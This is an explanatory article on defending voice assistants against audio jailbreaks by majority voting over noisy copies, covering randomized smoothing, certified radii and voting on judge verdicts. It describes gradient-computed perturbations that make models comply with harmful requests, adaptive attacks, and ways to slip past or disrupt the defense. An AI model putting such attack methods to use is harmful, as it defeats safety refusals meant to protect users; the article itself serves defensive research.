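# Majority voting over noisy audio copies as a defense for voice assistants

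## What is the defense, and what is it meant to stop?

Majority voting over noisy copies is a proposed defense for voice assistants that run on audio-language models, which take speech or other sound as input and answer in text or speech. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get around the refusal by mixing a faint, deliberately computed sound into the recording. To counter this, the assistant makes several copies of each recording, adds fresh random noise to every copy, and runs the model on each one. It then treats the answers as votes on whether to refuse and what to return. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's output with the output it gives most often on noisy copies of the input. Smoothing carries a mathematical guarantee for models that sort inputs into fixed classes.

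### How a waveform becomes an answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. At 16,000 samples per second, a four-second question takes 64,000 numbers. Early systems transcribed the recording and passed the text to a language model. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach carries transcription errors into the answer and loses tone of voice and other non-verbal cues.

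Newer models skip the transcript. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes their three typical parts. An audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, a projection (also called an adapter or connector) converts those vectors into the form the language model takes as input, and the language model produces the answer. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) still treats this as the established pattern.

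*Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions for one open model. The system first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, a neural network, turns the columns into vectors of 1,280 numbers at a rate of 50 per second. A pooling step then merges neighboring vectors, leaving one for every 40 milliseconds of sound. A two-layer network projects each of these into the space where the language model represents pieces of text. The language model, which has 7 billion parameters, takes them in alongside any written instruction, much as it would word fragments. The four-second question has gone from 64,000 samples to 400 columns, then 200 vectors, then 100.

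### Why sound gives an attacker room

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. Jailbreaks of text models often add a string of odd characters after the question. An attacker has to search for that string among discrete choices, because a character can't change by a small amount. Audio is easier to attack because each of the 64,000 samples can move up or down by an amount too small to hear. Every step from waveform to answer is also differentiable, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether raising or lowering each sample makes a chosen answer more likely.

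Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) did this in *SpeechGuard*, using speech models they had built. Their target was an agreeable opening that repeats the question, such as "Sure, here is how to rob a bank", because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. Each round of the attack computed the gradient, moved every audio sample a tiny step in the direction that made the target more likely, and ran the model again. The attack stopped at the first harmful and relevant answer, or after 100 rounds. Such a procedure produces an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to a recording, computed to change the model's behavior.

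Some systems round the encoder's vectors to the nearest entries of a fixed codebook, so the language model receives discrete codes. This rounding does not prevent attacks. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) successfully attacked one such system by computing gradients as though the rounding step were absent.

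How small is small? The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses in decibels (dB) how much stronger the speech is than the added sound. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, write it as

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

where x is the speech, δ is the added sound, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher value means a quieter addition. Someone who dictates a message while a radio plays in the background at a tenth of the amplitude of the voice makes a recording at 20 dB. At 60 dB the added sound has a thousandth of the speech's amplitude, and it was at roughly this level that the attacks by Peri and colleagues succeeded about nine times in ten.

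The defense also adds sound, in the form of Gaussian noise. This is a series of independent random numbers, one for each sample, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The standard deviation of that curve, written σ, is the noise level. The noise sounds like a steady hiss and rarely jailbreaks anything on its own. On the models that Peri and colleagues had trained, random noise got a harmful answer in fewer than 8 percent of cases, even at 30 dB, where its amplitude is around thirty times that of a perturbation at 60 dB. The computed perturbation's success depends on its exact shape far more than on its loudness, and the defense tries to exploit that dependence.

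Majority voting over noisy copies is meant to stop one kind of attack, the computed perturbation. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by where they intervene. Semantic attacks change the words, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a story. Acoustic attacks change the manner of speaking, such as accent or emotion. Signal attacks, which include the computed perturbation, alter the waveform directly. Embedding attacks target the model's internal representations.

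### One request, ten copies

Suppose a person asks how to rob a bank in a recording that also contains a perturbation at 60 dB, which makes the undefended model comply. The counts below are invented to show the mechanism. The steps come from *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which used them on written prompts, with noise replacing its random character changes.

The assistant receives the recording and cannot tell whether anything is hidden in it. It makes ten copies and adds independent Gaussian noise to each, for example, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. If a typical speech sample has an amplitude of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 0.003. All ten copies contain the same question and the same perturbation, and differ only in the added noise.

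Each copy then goes through the encoder, the projection and the language model separately, producing ten answers. The model declines in eight of them, each worded differently, and starts to explain how to rob a bank in the other two.

A judge labels each answer harmful or harmless. The judge can range from a simple search for a telltale phrase to another large language model. Robey and colleagues list both, along with trained classifiers and human labelers. Here the judge labels two answers harmful and eight harmless.

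The last step compares the share of harmful answers, two in ten, with a vote threshold above which the system treats the request as an attack. Robey and colleagues set the threshold to one half unless they say otherwise. Two in ten is below that, so the system returns one of the eight harmless answers, and the person hears a refusal. If seven answers had been harmful, the system could have refused outright. Published rules differ on this case, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority even if most answers are harmful.

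In the successful case, the attack failed on most of the copies, and the vote kept the two exceptions from reaching the user without ever flagging an attack. An ordinary question about the bank's opening hours goes through the same process. All ten answers are judged harmless, and the user receives one of them. This requires ten runs of the model, and the added hiss may garble a word.

### Why the noise might work

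Adding noise often stops the perturbation from working, even though the perturbation remains in every copy. Peri and colleagues describe the noise as able to "drown out" the perturbation, and Feng and colleagues classify added noise as "purification". The attacker tuned the perturbation to one exact waveform so that the encoder would give the language model vectors that make it comply. Noise changes the waveform, which changes those vectors. The attack by Peri and colleagues stopped at its first success, so the perturbation had probably altered the recording only just enough to work, and a small change in almost any direction might undo its effect.

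Spoken words withstand noise better than the attack does because they spread over thousands of samples, and both people and speech encoders can recognize them through a fair amount of hiss. Moderate noise should therefore disrupt the attack but leave the question intact. The model can then process the question without the attack's influence, which allows its safety training to take effect.

Robey and colleagues found some early support for this idea in text. They took character strings that jailbroke language models and randomly altered a small percentage of the characters. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer, often fell more than tenfold. They vote over several altered copies because an attack may still work on any single one.

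This account assumes that the attacker ignores the noise. An attacker who expects it can use an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, and look for a perturbation that works across many random draws of noise instead of on one waveform. When Peri and colleagues tried adaptive attacks against their own noise defense, some still succeeded, though less often and only with louder perturbations that were easier to hear.

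### Where the method comes from

The defense grew out of work on image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) studied a smoothed classifier that returns the class the original classifier would be most likely to choose after Gaussian noise is added to the image. Two earlier papers had proposed the same construction with looser guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest guarantee possible for Gaussian noise. Their result assumes nothing about the underlying network, which is a large part of why others have tried to apply it to much larger models.

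In 2021, Olivier and Raj observed that 100 noisy copies of one utterance typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models and with noise 15 dB below the speech. Since no whole sentence could win a majority, they voted word by word, using a tool that the US standards institute NIST had introduced in 1997 to merge the output of several recognizers.

SmoothLLM applied the approach to chatbots in 2023 and got around the wording problem by voting on the judge's verdicts. In 2024, Peri and colleagues added noise to a single copy of the audio and had their speech models answer once, without a vote. They called this time-domain noise flooding and described it as a simplified form of randomized smoothing with one forward pass.

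Two papers from 2025 extended voting to models that combine text with other inputs. In *SmoothGuard*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) make nine noisy copies and keep one clean original to preserve quality on ordinary requests. They group the ten answers into two clusters by meaning and return the most central answer in the larger cluster. This is close to the walk-through above, except that clustering replaces the judge. They describe the method for both sound and images but tested it only on images. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the judge, which labels each free-form answer harmful or harmless. This gives the 2019 guarantee the labels it needs. Seferis and colleagues also worked with images.

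### Lowering attack success is one aim, proving safety another

Cohen and colleagues distinguish empirical defenses, which seem to withstand the attacks people have tried, from certified ones, which come with a proof covering every perturbation up to a stated size. An empirical result covers only the attacks someone ran, and more capable attackers later broke many defenses that had looked strong when they appeared. A certificate proves, at a stated confidence, that no perturbation below the stated size changes the smoothed decision. Seferis and colleagues explain that the vote depends on a whole cloud of noisy points around the input, which a small shift of the input cannot change much.

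The same noisy copies can be used to stop attacks or to prove robustness. Ten may well stop an attack in practice, but a useful proof needs many more. Suppose all ten verdicts in the walk-through had been "harmless". At 99.9 percent confidence, this would show only that at least 50.1 percent of all possible noisy copies would earn that verdict, and a proof based on so small a majority covers almost no perturbation. A thousand unanimous verdicts would raise the figure to 99.3 percent.

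Shamsaie and Modarressi separate the two aims more carefully than most. They study an agent that listens and speaks at the same time. The version meant for deployment was trained with noise but adds none in use. Attacks that force a response of the attacker's choosing succeeded against it 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for the undefended agent. Only a separate version, which draws noise 1,000 times for each decision, has a certified guarantee. That guarantee covers perturbations up to about 26 dB below the point where the speech stops masking them, or roughly a twentieth of the amplitude at that point. The attacks in the experiments ranged from 20 dB below that point up to the point itself, so the guarantee covers none of them. The 26 dB figure also depends on an estimate, which Shamsaie and Modarressi call heuristic, of how strongly the encoder reacts to small changes.

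## What does the vote guarantee when the output is a label?

Some audio systems return one label from a fixed list. A keyword spotter, for instance, classifies a short recording as "stop", "go" or one of a few other commands. The guarantee from image classification applies to such a system unchanged, because each noisy copy produces a vote for one of the same few labels. However, with 10,000 copies of a five-second recording, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least about 39 dB quieter than the noise the defense adds.

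### The theorem

Let x be a recording and f a classifier that gives it a label. The smoothed classifier returns the label that wins the vote over all possible noisy copies at noise level σ. Call that label's share of the votes p. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for x + δ whenever

‖δ‖ < R, with R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, as in the signal-to-noise formula, and R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the z for a given share. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. So if 90 percent of all noisy copies would be labeled "stop", no perturbation smaller than 1.28σ can make "stop" lose its majority.

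With more than two labels, the fuller formula also uses the runner-up's share of the vote: R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the winner's share and p_B is the runner-up's. It reduces to the shorter formula if we assume that every remaining vote goes to the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues make this assumption in practice because, on their images, most of the remaining votes did go to a single label.

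The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within a given radius, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the label is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes "go" for "stop" on the clean recording, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for nearby recordings. The certificate is still useful to a device that receives only the attacked recording. If the device certifies that recording with radius R and the attacker's change was smaller than R, the clean original lies within the radius and has the same label, so the attack has not changed the decision. However, the device cannot determine from the certificate how large the attacker's change was.

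### Why a small shift cannot swing the vote

If a recording is a single number, its noisy copies form a bell curve around that number, and an attacker who adds δ shifts the whole curve by δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the two curves overlap almost entirely. The classifier gives a point the same label whichever curve it came from, so the votes can change only to the extent that the curves differ. For a shift of one tenth of σ, the curves differ by 4 percent of their area, so no label can gain or lose more than 4 percentage points of the vote. A shift of σ raises that limit to 38 points.

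The same holds for a recording with 80,000 samples. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the distributions of noisy copies with and without the perturbation differ only along the direction of the perturbation. This reduces the problem to one number shifted by ‖δ‖.

To get the exact radius, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives the winning label to a share p of the copies, and looked for the one that loses the most votes when the recording shifts. An argument from statistical testing, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, identifies it. This worst classifier divides the space of recordings with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation and gives the rival label to everything on the side toward which the perturbation pushes. Its share for the winning label falls from p to

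Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the "stop" example, the 90 percent vote share could fall to 78 percent after a shift of 0.5σ, 61 percent after 1σ, and 50 percent after 1.28σ. These are the largest possible drops, and a real classifier may lose fewer votes. Setting the expression equal to one half gives the formula for R.

The argument assumes nothing about f, so f can be a language model followed by a judge, even if its outputs are random. This generality also makes the guarantee conservative. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because for any perturbation beyond R, there is some classifier with the same shares whose smoothed label changes. They also built an example in which the smoothed label is the same for every input, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. An attack may therefore exist just outside a small certified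 radius, or it may not.

### From a count of votes to a certificate

Nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, first runs f on a small batch of copies (100 in their experiments) to guess which label will win, then on a larger, fresh batch to estimate that label's share. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate, because the label may have won it partly by luck.

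The estimate has to be cautious. If k of n copies vote for the label, the Clopper-Pearson method (1934) finds the value of p at which k or more such votes would occur with probability α. The true share is at or above this value with confidence 1 − α, usually 99.9 percent (α = 0.001). CERTIFY puts this lower bound into the formula in place of p and returns the radius. If the bound is not above one half, CERTIFY abstains and returns no certificate.

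The calculation is simplest when all n copies agree, which happens with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/n). For nine copies the bound is 0.464, which is too low because a certificate requires a bound above 0.5. If p were exactly 0.5, nine copies would all agree once in 512 tries, which is more often than the one in 1,000 allowed at this confidence level. Ten copies would all agree once in 1,024 tries, so a certificate needs at least ten copies.

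| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.464 | none |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 20 | 0.708 | 0.55σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

These radii are upper limits. Even a classifier that gives every recording the same label, and so withstands any perturbation, gets a radius of at most 3.2σ from 10,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues say 4σ requires roughly 100,000 copies, but the formula gives 3.81σ for that number and reaches 4σ at about 218,000.

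The radius shrinks quickly when copies disagree. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.775 and the radius is 0.76σ, about half the radius for 100 unanimous copies. The earlier bank example, with eight harmless verdicts out of ten, has no certified radius at this confidence, because those counts show only that at least 28 percent of all noisy copies would receive a harmless verdict.

A device that needs only the label, without a radius, can use fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' second procedure, PREDICT, compares the two leading labels and abstains if the lead could plausibly have come from an even split. Otherwise it returns the leader, and the chance that this differs from the smoothed classifier's true label is at most α. The test is stricter than a simple majority. At α = 0.001, even ten matching votes lead to an abstention, because two evenly matched labels would each have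 one chance in 1,024 of winning all ten, and their combined chance exceeds one in 1,000. Eleven matching votes pass. When 100 copies split between two labels, the leader needs 67 votes. A plain majority vote over ten copies always returns a label, but it can't establish at this level of confidence that the theorem applies to that label.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, PREDICT abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by adding a perturbation slightly smaller than R. The theorem still holds, but the winning label may get barely more than half the votes, so PREDICT can't reliably identify the winner from a sample. A voice assistant would then have to refuse the request or ask the person to repeat it, so the attacker can disrupt the service without changing a decision.

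### How quiet a covered perturbation has to be

A radius of 3.2σ may sound generous, since it is more than three times the noise level. But σ describes the noise in one sample, while the radius limits the perturbation across the whole recording. To compare like with like, the noise needs the same treatment. Squared samples add up, so noise over d samples has a size close to σ√d. Five seconds at 16,000 samples per second make 80,000 samples, whose square root is about 283. A typical draw of noise therefore has a size of 283σ, and the largest perturbation that 10,000 copies can certify is 88 times smaller. In decibels,

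gap = 20 · log₁₀(σ√d / R) = 10 · log₁₀(d) − 20 · log₁₀(Φ⁻¹(p))

which comes to 49 − 10 = 39 dB. A hundred unanimous copies leave a gap of about 46 dB, and ten leave one of about 100 dB. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies narrows the gap by only 1.5 dB.

If the noise is 30 dB below the speech, as in the bank example, 10,000 unanimous copies of a five-second recording cover perturbations 69 dB or more below the speech. The computed perturbation in that example was 60 dB below the speech, so its amplitude is nearly three times too large for the certificate. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, the certificate covers a change of about 0.000036 to every sample, which is hardly more than one step of an ordinary 16-bit recording. Because the radius limits only the total size of the perturbation, the certificate also covers a change of 0.01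 to a single sample if the others stay the same.

Louder noise would extend the guarantee to louder perturbations. The noise would have to be 21 dB below the speech to certify against a perturbation 60 dB below the speech, and 9 dB above the speech to certify against one 30 dB below. In both cases the classifier would still have to give the same label to almost every copy. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) names this tolerance for Gaussian noise as the main requirement of the defense. Cohen and colleagues trained their image classifiers on noisy pictures to build the same tolerance, and found that training with too little noise hurt more than training with too much.

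Even with such training, accuracy drops. On ImageNet, with σ at 0.25, the smoothed classifier labeled 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent were both labeled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ at 1, it could certify a radius of 3, but only for 12 percent of images, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 percent.

The gap between noise and certified perturbation also grows with the length of the recording, because the noise's total energy increases with length while the certified radius depends only on σ and p. Each doubling of the length adds 3 dB. With 10,000 copies, the gap is 32 dB for one second, 39 dB for five, 47 dB for thirty and 50 dB for a minute. In a long recording, an attacker can therefore exceed the radius with a sound so faint that no single moment stands out.

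Cohen and colleagues considered the same worry for images, where higher resolution means more pixels, and argued that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the noise, so the original image can tolerate twice the σ, which doubles the radius. A higher sampling rate does the same for sound, since the added samples largely repeat their neighbors. A longer recording usually adds new words instead. That may still help if the label depends on something present throughout, such as who is speaking. It helps little when one word in a spoken request decides the label, because making the request longer doesn't make that word longer.

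The guarantee covers perturbations of limited total size, but many attacks limit only the change to each audio sample. The 2021 study describes smoothing as not certifiable for such limits, though the defense also performed well in tests against these attacks. Dividing R by √d does give a certificate for them, which is how the 0.000036 above was calculated. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* that certificates for limits other than total size shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, and consider them too small to be useful.

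### Keywords, dog barks and the place where the noise goes in

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied these calculations to two collections of real recordings. Speech Commands has one-second clips of spoken keywords in 12 classes, and ESC-50 has environmental sounds, which they cut or padded to five seconds. They brought all clips to the same average level, trained a small neural network on each collection with some noise added, and ran CERTIFY with 10,000 copies at 99.9 percent confidence.

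Their main score is the share of clips that get the correct label and a certified radius above zero. They also convert the median radius to a signal-to-noise ratio, where a lower number means the certificate covers louder perturbations.

| Noise level σ | Keywords: certified accuracy | Keywords: median ratio | Environmental sounds: certified accuracy | Environmental sounds: median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
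| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

The figures match the derivation to the decimal place for clips with an average level (root mean square) of 1. At that level, noise with σ = 0.0025 is 52 dB below the sound. Adding the 32 dB gap for one-second clips gives 84 dB, and adding the 39 dB gap for five-second clips gives 91 dB. Park and colleagues attribute the difference between the two collections to the energies of the recordings. At equal average level, a clip five times as long has five times the energy, or 7 dB more, so length explains the whole difference.

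The median radius is 3.198σ in every row, the maximum possible with 10,000 copies. This means that all 10,000 copies agreed on at least half of the clips that went into each median, and only the number of copies limited the radius. The keyword spotter lost almost no accuracy as the noise grew eightfold, so it could probably have tolerated more noise. This is encouraging for a small network that chooses among 12 labels and was trained with noise, but it is weaker evidence about a large model that has to follow a whole spoken request.

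The paper is mainly about what a certificate refers to. Audio software rarely feeds a raw waveform to a classifier. It first adjusts the volume, may cut off extreme samples, and computes a spectrogram. The theorem certifies perturbations at the point where the noise is added, so the same radius can mean different things depending on which of these steps come before the noise.

Adding noise to the spectrogram gives a certificate about changes to the spectrogram. At σ = 0.02, certified accuracy on environmental sounds was 68.42 percent with noise on the spectrogram and 65.53 percent with noise on the waveform. On keywords, the figures were 91.59 and 92.10 percent. An attacker who adds sound to a recording changes the waveform, so the higher figure for environmental sounds does not show that spectrogram noise protects better against that attacker. The conversion from waveform to spectrogram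 takes logarithms, so a faint sound added in a nearly silent frequency band can change the spectrogram a great deal. A radius around the spectrogram therefore does not translate into any fixed radius around the waveform.

How audible a perturbation of radius R is also depends on the recording's volume. Doubling the recording's amplitude while R stays fixed makes the certified perturbation 6 dB quieter relative to the sound. Park and colleagues recommend setting the volume once, based on the recording before noise is added, and reporting the signal-to-noise ratio alongside the radius.

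Processing the audio after adding noise changes which system the certificate describes. In one test, Park and colleagues clipped every sample to the range from −1 to 1 after adding noise. Certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 fell from 92.25 to 80.05 percent on keywords and from 68.70 to 53.70 percent on environmental sounds. The certificate is still valid for the same set of waveform perturbations, but it now describes the classifier combined with clipping, so it applies only to devices that clip their input in the same way.

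The paper also reports that clipping and a form of volume adjustment changed the effective size of the disturbance by factors of roughly 230 to 351. Those factors depend heavily on the test's settings. The original sound has an average level of 1, so many of its samples already lie outside the permitted range, and clipping removes much of the sound along with a little noise. The factor of 351 comes from rescaling each noisy recording by its peak. This does not match the paper's formula, which restores the original peak and would leave noise this faint almost unchanged. The distinction between the certificates still holds, but these factors don't reliably indicate how much ordinary audio processing would matter.

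### Recognizing a speaker

Speaker identification is closer to what a voice assistant does, and its output is still a label, the name of an enrolled person. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (AAAI 2025), Korzh, Karimov and colleagues present what they believe are the first provable guarantees for this task. A neural network turns each recording into a unit vector. The system averages the vectors of five recordings for each enrolled speaker and assigns a new recording to the speaker whose average is nearest.

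Their certificate averages vectors instead of counting votes. The system adds noise to many copies of the recording, computes a vector for each and takes the mean. It then computes φ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much closer the mean is to the nearest speaker than to the second nearest. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(φ), the plain method's formula with φ in place of p. If the system cannot confidently identify the two nearest speakers, it draws more copies, and it abstains if 100,000 are not enough.

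In the standard setting, Korzh and colleagues used three-second recordings, 1,118 enrolled speakers and σ = 0.01. Without smoothing, their two networks correctly identified 95.0 and 88.3 percent of test recordings. Their plots of certified accuracy at this setting extend to radii of roughly 0.004, or 0.4σ, which is about 55 dB below the noise. For speech with an amplitude of 0.1, that would be 75 dB below the voice. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) reports an attack that causes an error rate of 99.2 percent with perturbations up to 57.2 dB below the voice, which its tests of sound quality rate as imperceptible. A perturbation at that level has about eight times the amplitude that the certificate would cover.

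Part of the shortfall comes from the averaging. Korzh and colleagues tried the method of Cohen and colleagues with a fixed set of speakers, and it certified larger radii than their own. They prefer their version because it works directly on the vectors and doesn't need class probabilities, which suits systems that keep enrolling new people.

The stated confidence is also questionable, because the procedure relies on one confidence interval for each enrolled speaker and another for φ, and each can fail with probability 0.001. The paper's formula gives a chance of about 67 percent that at least one of 1,119 intervals fails. If one fails, the certificate may still be correct, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Requiring 99.9 percent confidence for all the intervals together would widen the margin on φ by about 40 percent, but Korzh and colleagues found that changing α made little difference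 to their results.

Longer recordings improved certified accuracy up to a point, as expected when the whole recording carries the speaker's identity. Smoothing also increased errors on ordinary recordings. For the more accurate network, the equal error rate, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, rose from 0.34 to 0.89 percent.

Under the attacks that Korzh and colleagues ran, both the smoothed and the original network kept their accuracy at perturbation sizes well beyond the certified radii. They caution that stronger attacks exist and could bring the measured robustness closer to the certified figure. Each certificate also covers only one recording, so a new recording of the same person needs its own. The guarantee does not cover cloned voices, because a clone is a new recording rather than a small perturbation of an existing one.

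## How can answers be put to a vote when no two are worded alike?

A voice assistant answers in sentences, which are hard to count as votes. Suppose two noisy copies of the bank question get the answers "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and "That isn't something I can assist with". A person would count two refusals, but a program that compares strings would count one vote for each of two different answers.

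If every possible string counts as its own label, the number of labels is very large. Seferis and colleagues put this number at T^L, where T is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the model's vocabulary and L is the maximum answer length in tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of at most 20 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁰ labels. Ten copies would typically produce ten different labels with one vote each.

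More copies would not help much. Olivier and Raj estimated that finding the most likely transcript of a noisy recording would take thousands of runs, and their vote over 100 whole transcripts was no more accurate than a single run. Voting on answers is harder, because the speaker's words limit what a transcript can contain, while an answer can vary in length and in the order of its points. Many assistants also choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies can get different answers.

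### Voting on a judge's verdicts

SmoothLLM counts verdicts instead of strings. Its random changes to a written prompt, which Gaussian noise replaces for a recording, insert new characters, replace scattered ones or replace one unbroken stretch. Once the model has answered all N copies, a judge gives each answer R a value JB(R), which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Robey and colleagues define the outcome of the vote as

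V = 1 if (JB(R₁) + … + JB(R_N)) / N > γ, and V = 0 otherwise

where γ is the vote threshold. The system then returns a random answer from among those whose verdict equals V. With ten copies and γ = 1/2, six harmful answers make V equal to 1. Five do not, because the share has to exceed the threshold, so an even split goes to the harmless side.

Labeling each answer as harmful or harmless makes its wording irrelevant to the vote, but it discards every other difference. A helpful answer, a polite refusal and a reply to a misheard question all count as harmless, and each has the same chance of reaching the user.

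When V is 1, this rule returns a harmful answer. Robey and colleagues describe the vote as a way to detect adversarial prompts, but their algorithm does not act on the detection. A deployed assistant could give a fixed refusal instead.

Whether that is practical depends on the judge. For one of their four attacks, Robey and colleagues used a keyword list, which counts an answer as a jailbreak unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This makes sense in a test containing only harmful requests. But if someone asks about the bank's opening hours, probably none of the ten answers contains such a phrase, so V is 1. SmoothLLM's rule then returns one of the ten normal answers. With the keyword list, an assistant that refused whenever V was 1 would refuse nearly every ordinary request. It would need a judge that recognizes harm, such as the trained classifier Llama Guard, which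 Robey and colleagues used for another attack, or GPT-4, which they used for the remaining two.

Keyword lists also mislabel answers. The list for open models includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", so a plain "I can't help with that" counts as a jailbreak. It also includes "As an", so a set of robbery instructions with the words "As an alternative" counts as harmless. Robey and colleagues report that when they changed 20 percent of the characters, the model sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained no listed phrase. A voice assistant that cannot make out a noisy question might well answer "Could you repeat that?", which would also count as a jailbreak.

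Robey and colleagues also test a second version of the vote, meant to preserve quality on ordinary requests. It raises the threshold to γ = (N − 1)/N, so that V is 1 only if all N answers are harmful. According to the paper, when V is 0 the system returns the model's answer to the original prompt. Taken literally, this rule gives no protection. If a jailbreak works on the original prompt but fails on at least one copy, V is 0 and the user receives the jailbroken answer to the original. If it works on every copy, the user receives one of those answers. Yet Robey and colleagues report that this version cut one attack's success rate on the model Vicuna from 58 percent to zero, so the program they tested probably followed a different rule. The opposite condition would fit their results, at least with a judge that looks for refusals. Under that condition, the system would return the answer to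 the original prompt only if no copy led to a refusal, and would otherwise return one of the refusals.

### Rewording the request instead of adding noise

Changing random characters can garble a request. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, keep the vote on verdicts but make the copies by rewriting the prompt. Their method, SemanticSmooth, can rewrite a prompt in seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating it into French, summarizing it, paraphrasing it, or reformatting it with headings and lists. The language model does the rewriting itself and samples its words at random, so the same instruction gives a different copy each time.

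Different attacks call for different kinds of rewriting. If an attacker has added a string of odd characters, correcting the spelling replaces much of it. If the attacker has wrapped the request in a story, a summary may drop the story, while a spelling check leaves it intact. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network that reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each kind of rewriting. Training rewards the network when a rewritten attack leads to a refusal and when a rewritten ordinary request leads to a correct answer.

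The judge, GPT-3.5, labels each response as an answer or a refusal, without assessing harm. The system then returns a random response from those with the more common label. This works for both kinds of request because the assistant answers most copies of an ordinary question and refuses most copies of a disarmed attack. The formula doesn't specify what happens in a tie.

SemanticSmooth works on text, so a voice assistant would first have to transcribe the request. Transcription would remove the perturbation from the language model's input, unless the perturbation had changed the transcript, but it would also remove the tone of voice and other sounds that newer models use.

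### Grouping answers that mean the same

Seferis and colleagues also propose a vote with as many candidates as there are distinct meanings. It needs a second language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and it runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the first noisy copy and store its answer with a count of one.
2. For each further copy, ask the second model whether the new answer means the same as one already stored.
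3. If it does, add one to the stored answer's count and discard the new wording. If not, store the new answer with a count of one.
4. After the last copy, return the stored answer with the highest count, along with the count.

The first answer in each group represents that group. Ten answers take nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings. The largest group wins even if it is far from a majority. If two groups tie, the program keeps the one it checks first.

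The order of the copies can also affect the groups, because two answers can each match a third without matching each other. For example, "The bank opens at nine" and "The bank opens a little after nine" may each seem equivalent to "The bank opens around nine" but not to each other. If the "around nine" answer comes first, all three can end up in one group, but if it comes last, the other two have already started separate groups.

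Grouping answers is easy when an assistant can only do a few things. Seferis and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose model must choose a command such as "gripper-open" or "base-turn-left-slow". Each command is a group, and the second model only has to correct typing errors. An assistant that switches lights on and off could use the same method.

Seferis and colleagues treat voting on harm as a special case with two groups, harmful and harmless. They point out that this version outputs only the winning label. It still needs a rule for choosing which answer to give the user, such as SmoothLLM's random pick.

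### Clustering answers by their embeddings

SmoothGuard replaces the second language model with a geometric calculation. Su and colleagues pass each of the ten answers through RoBERTa, a small language model that converts text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content tend to get similar embeddings.

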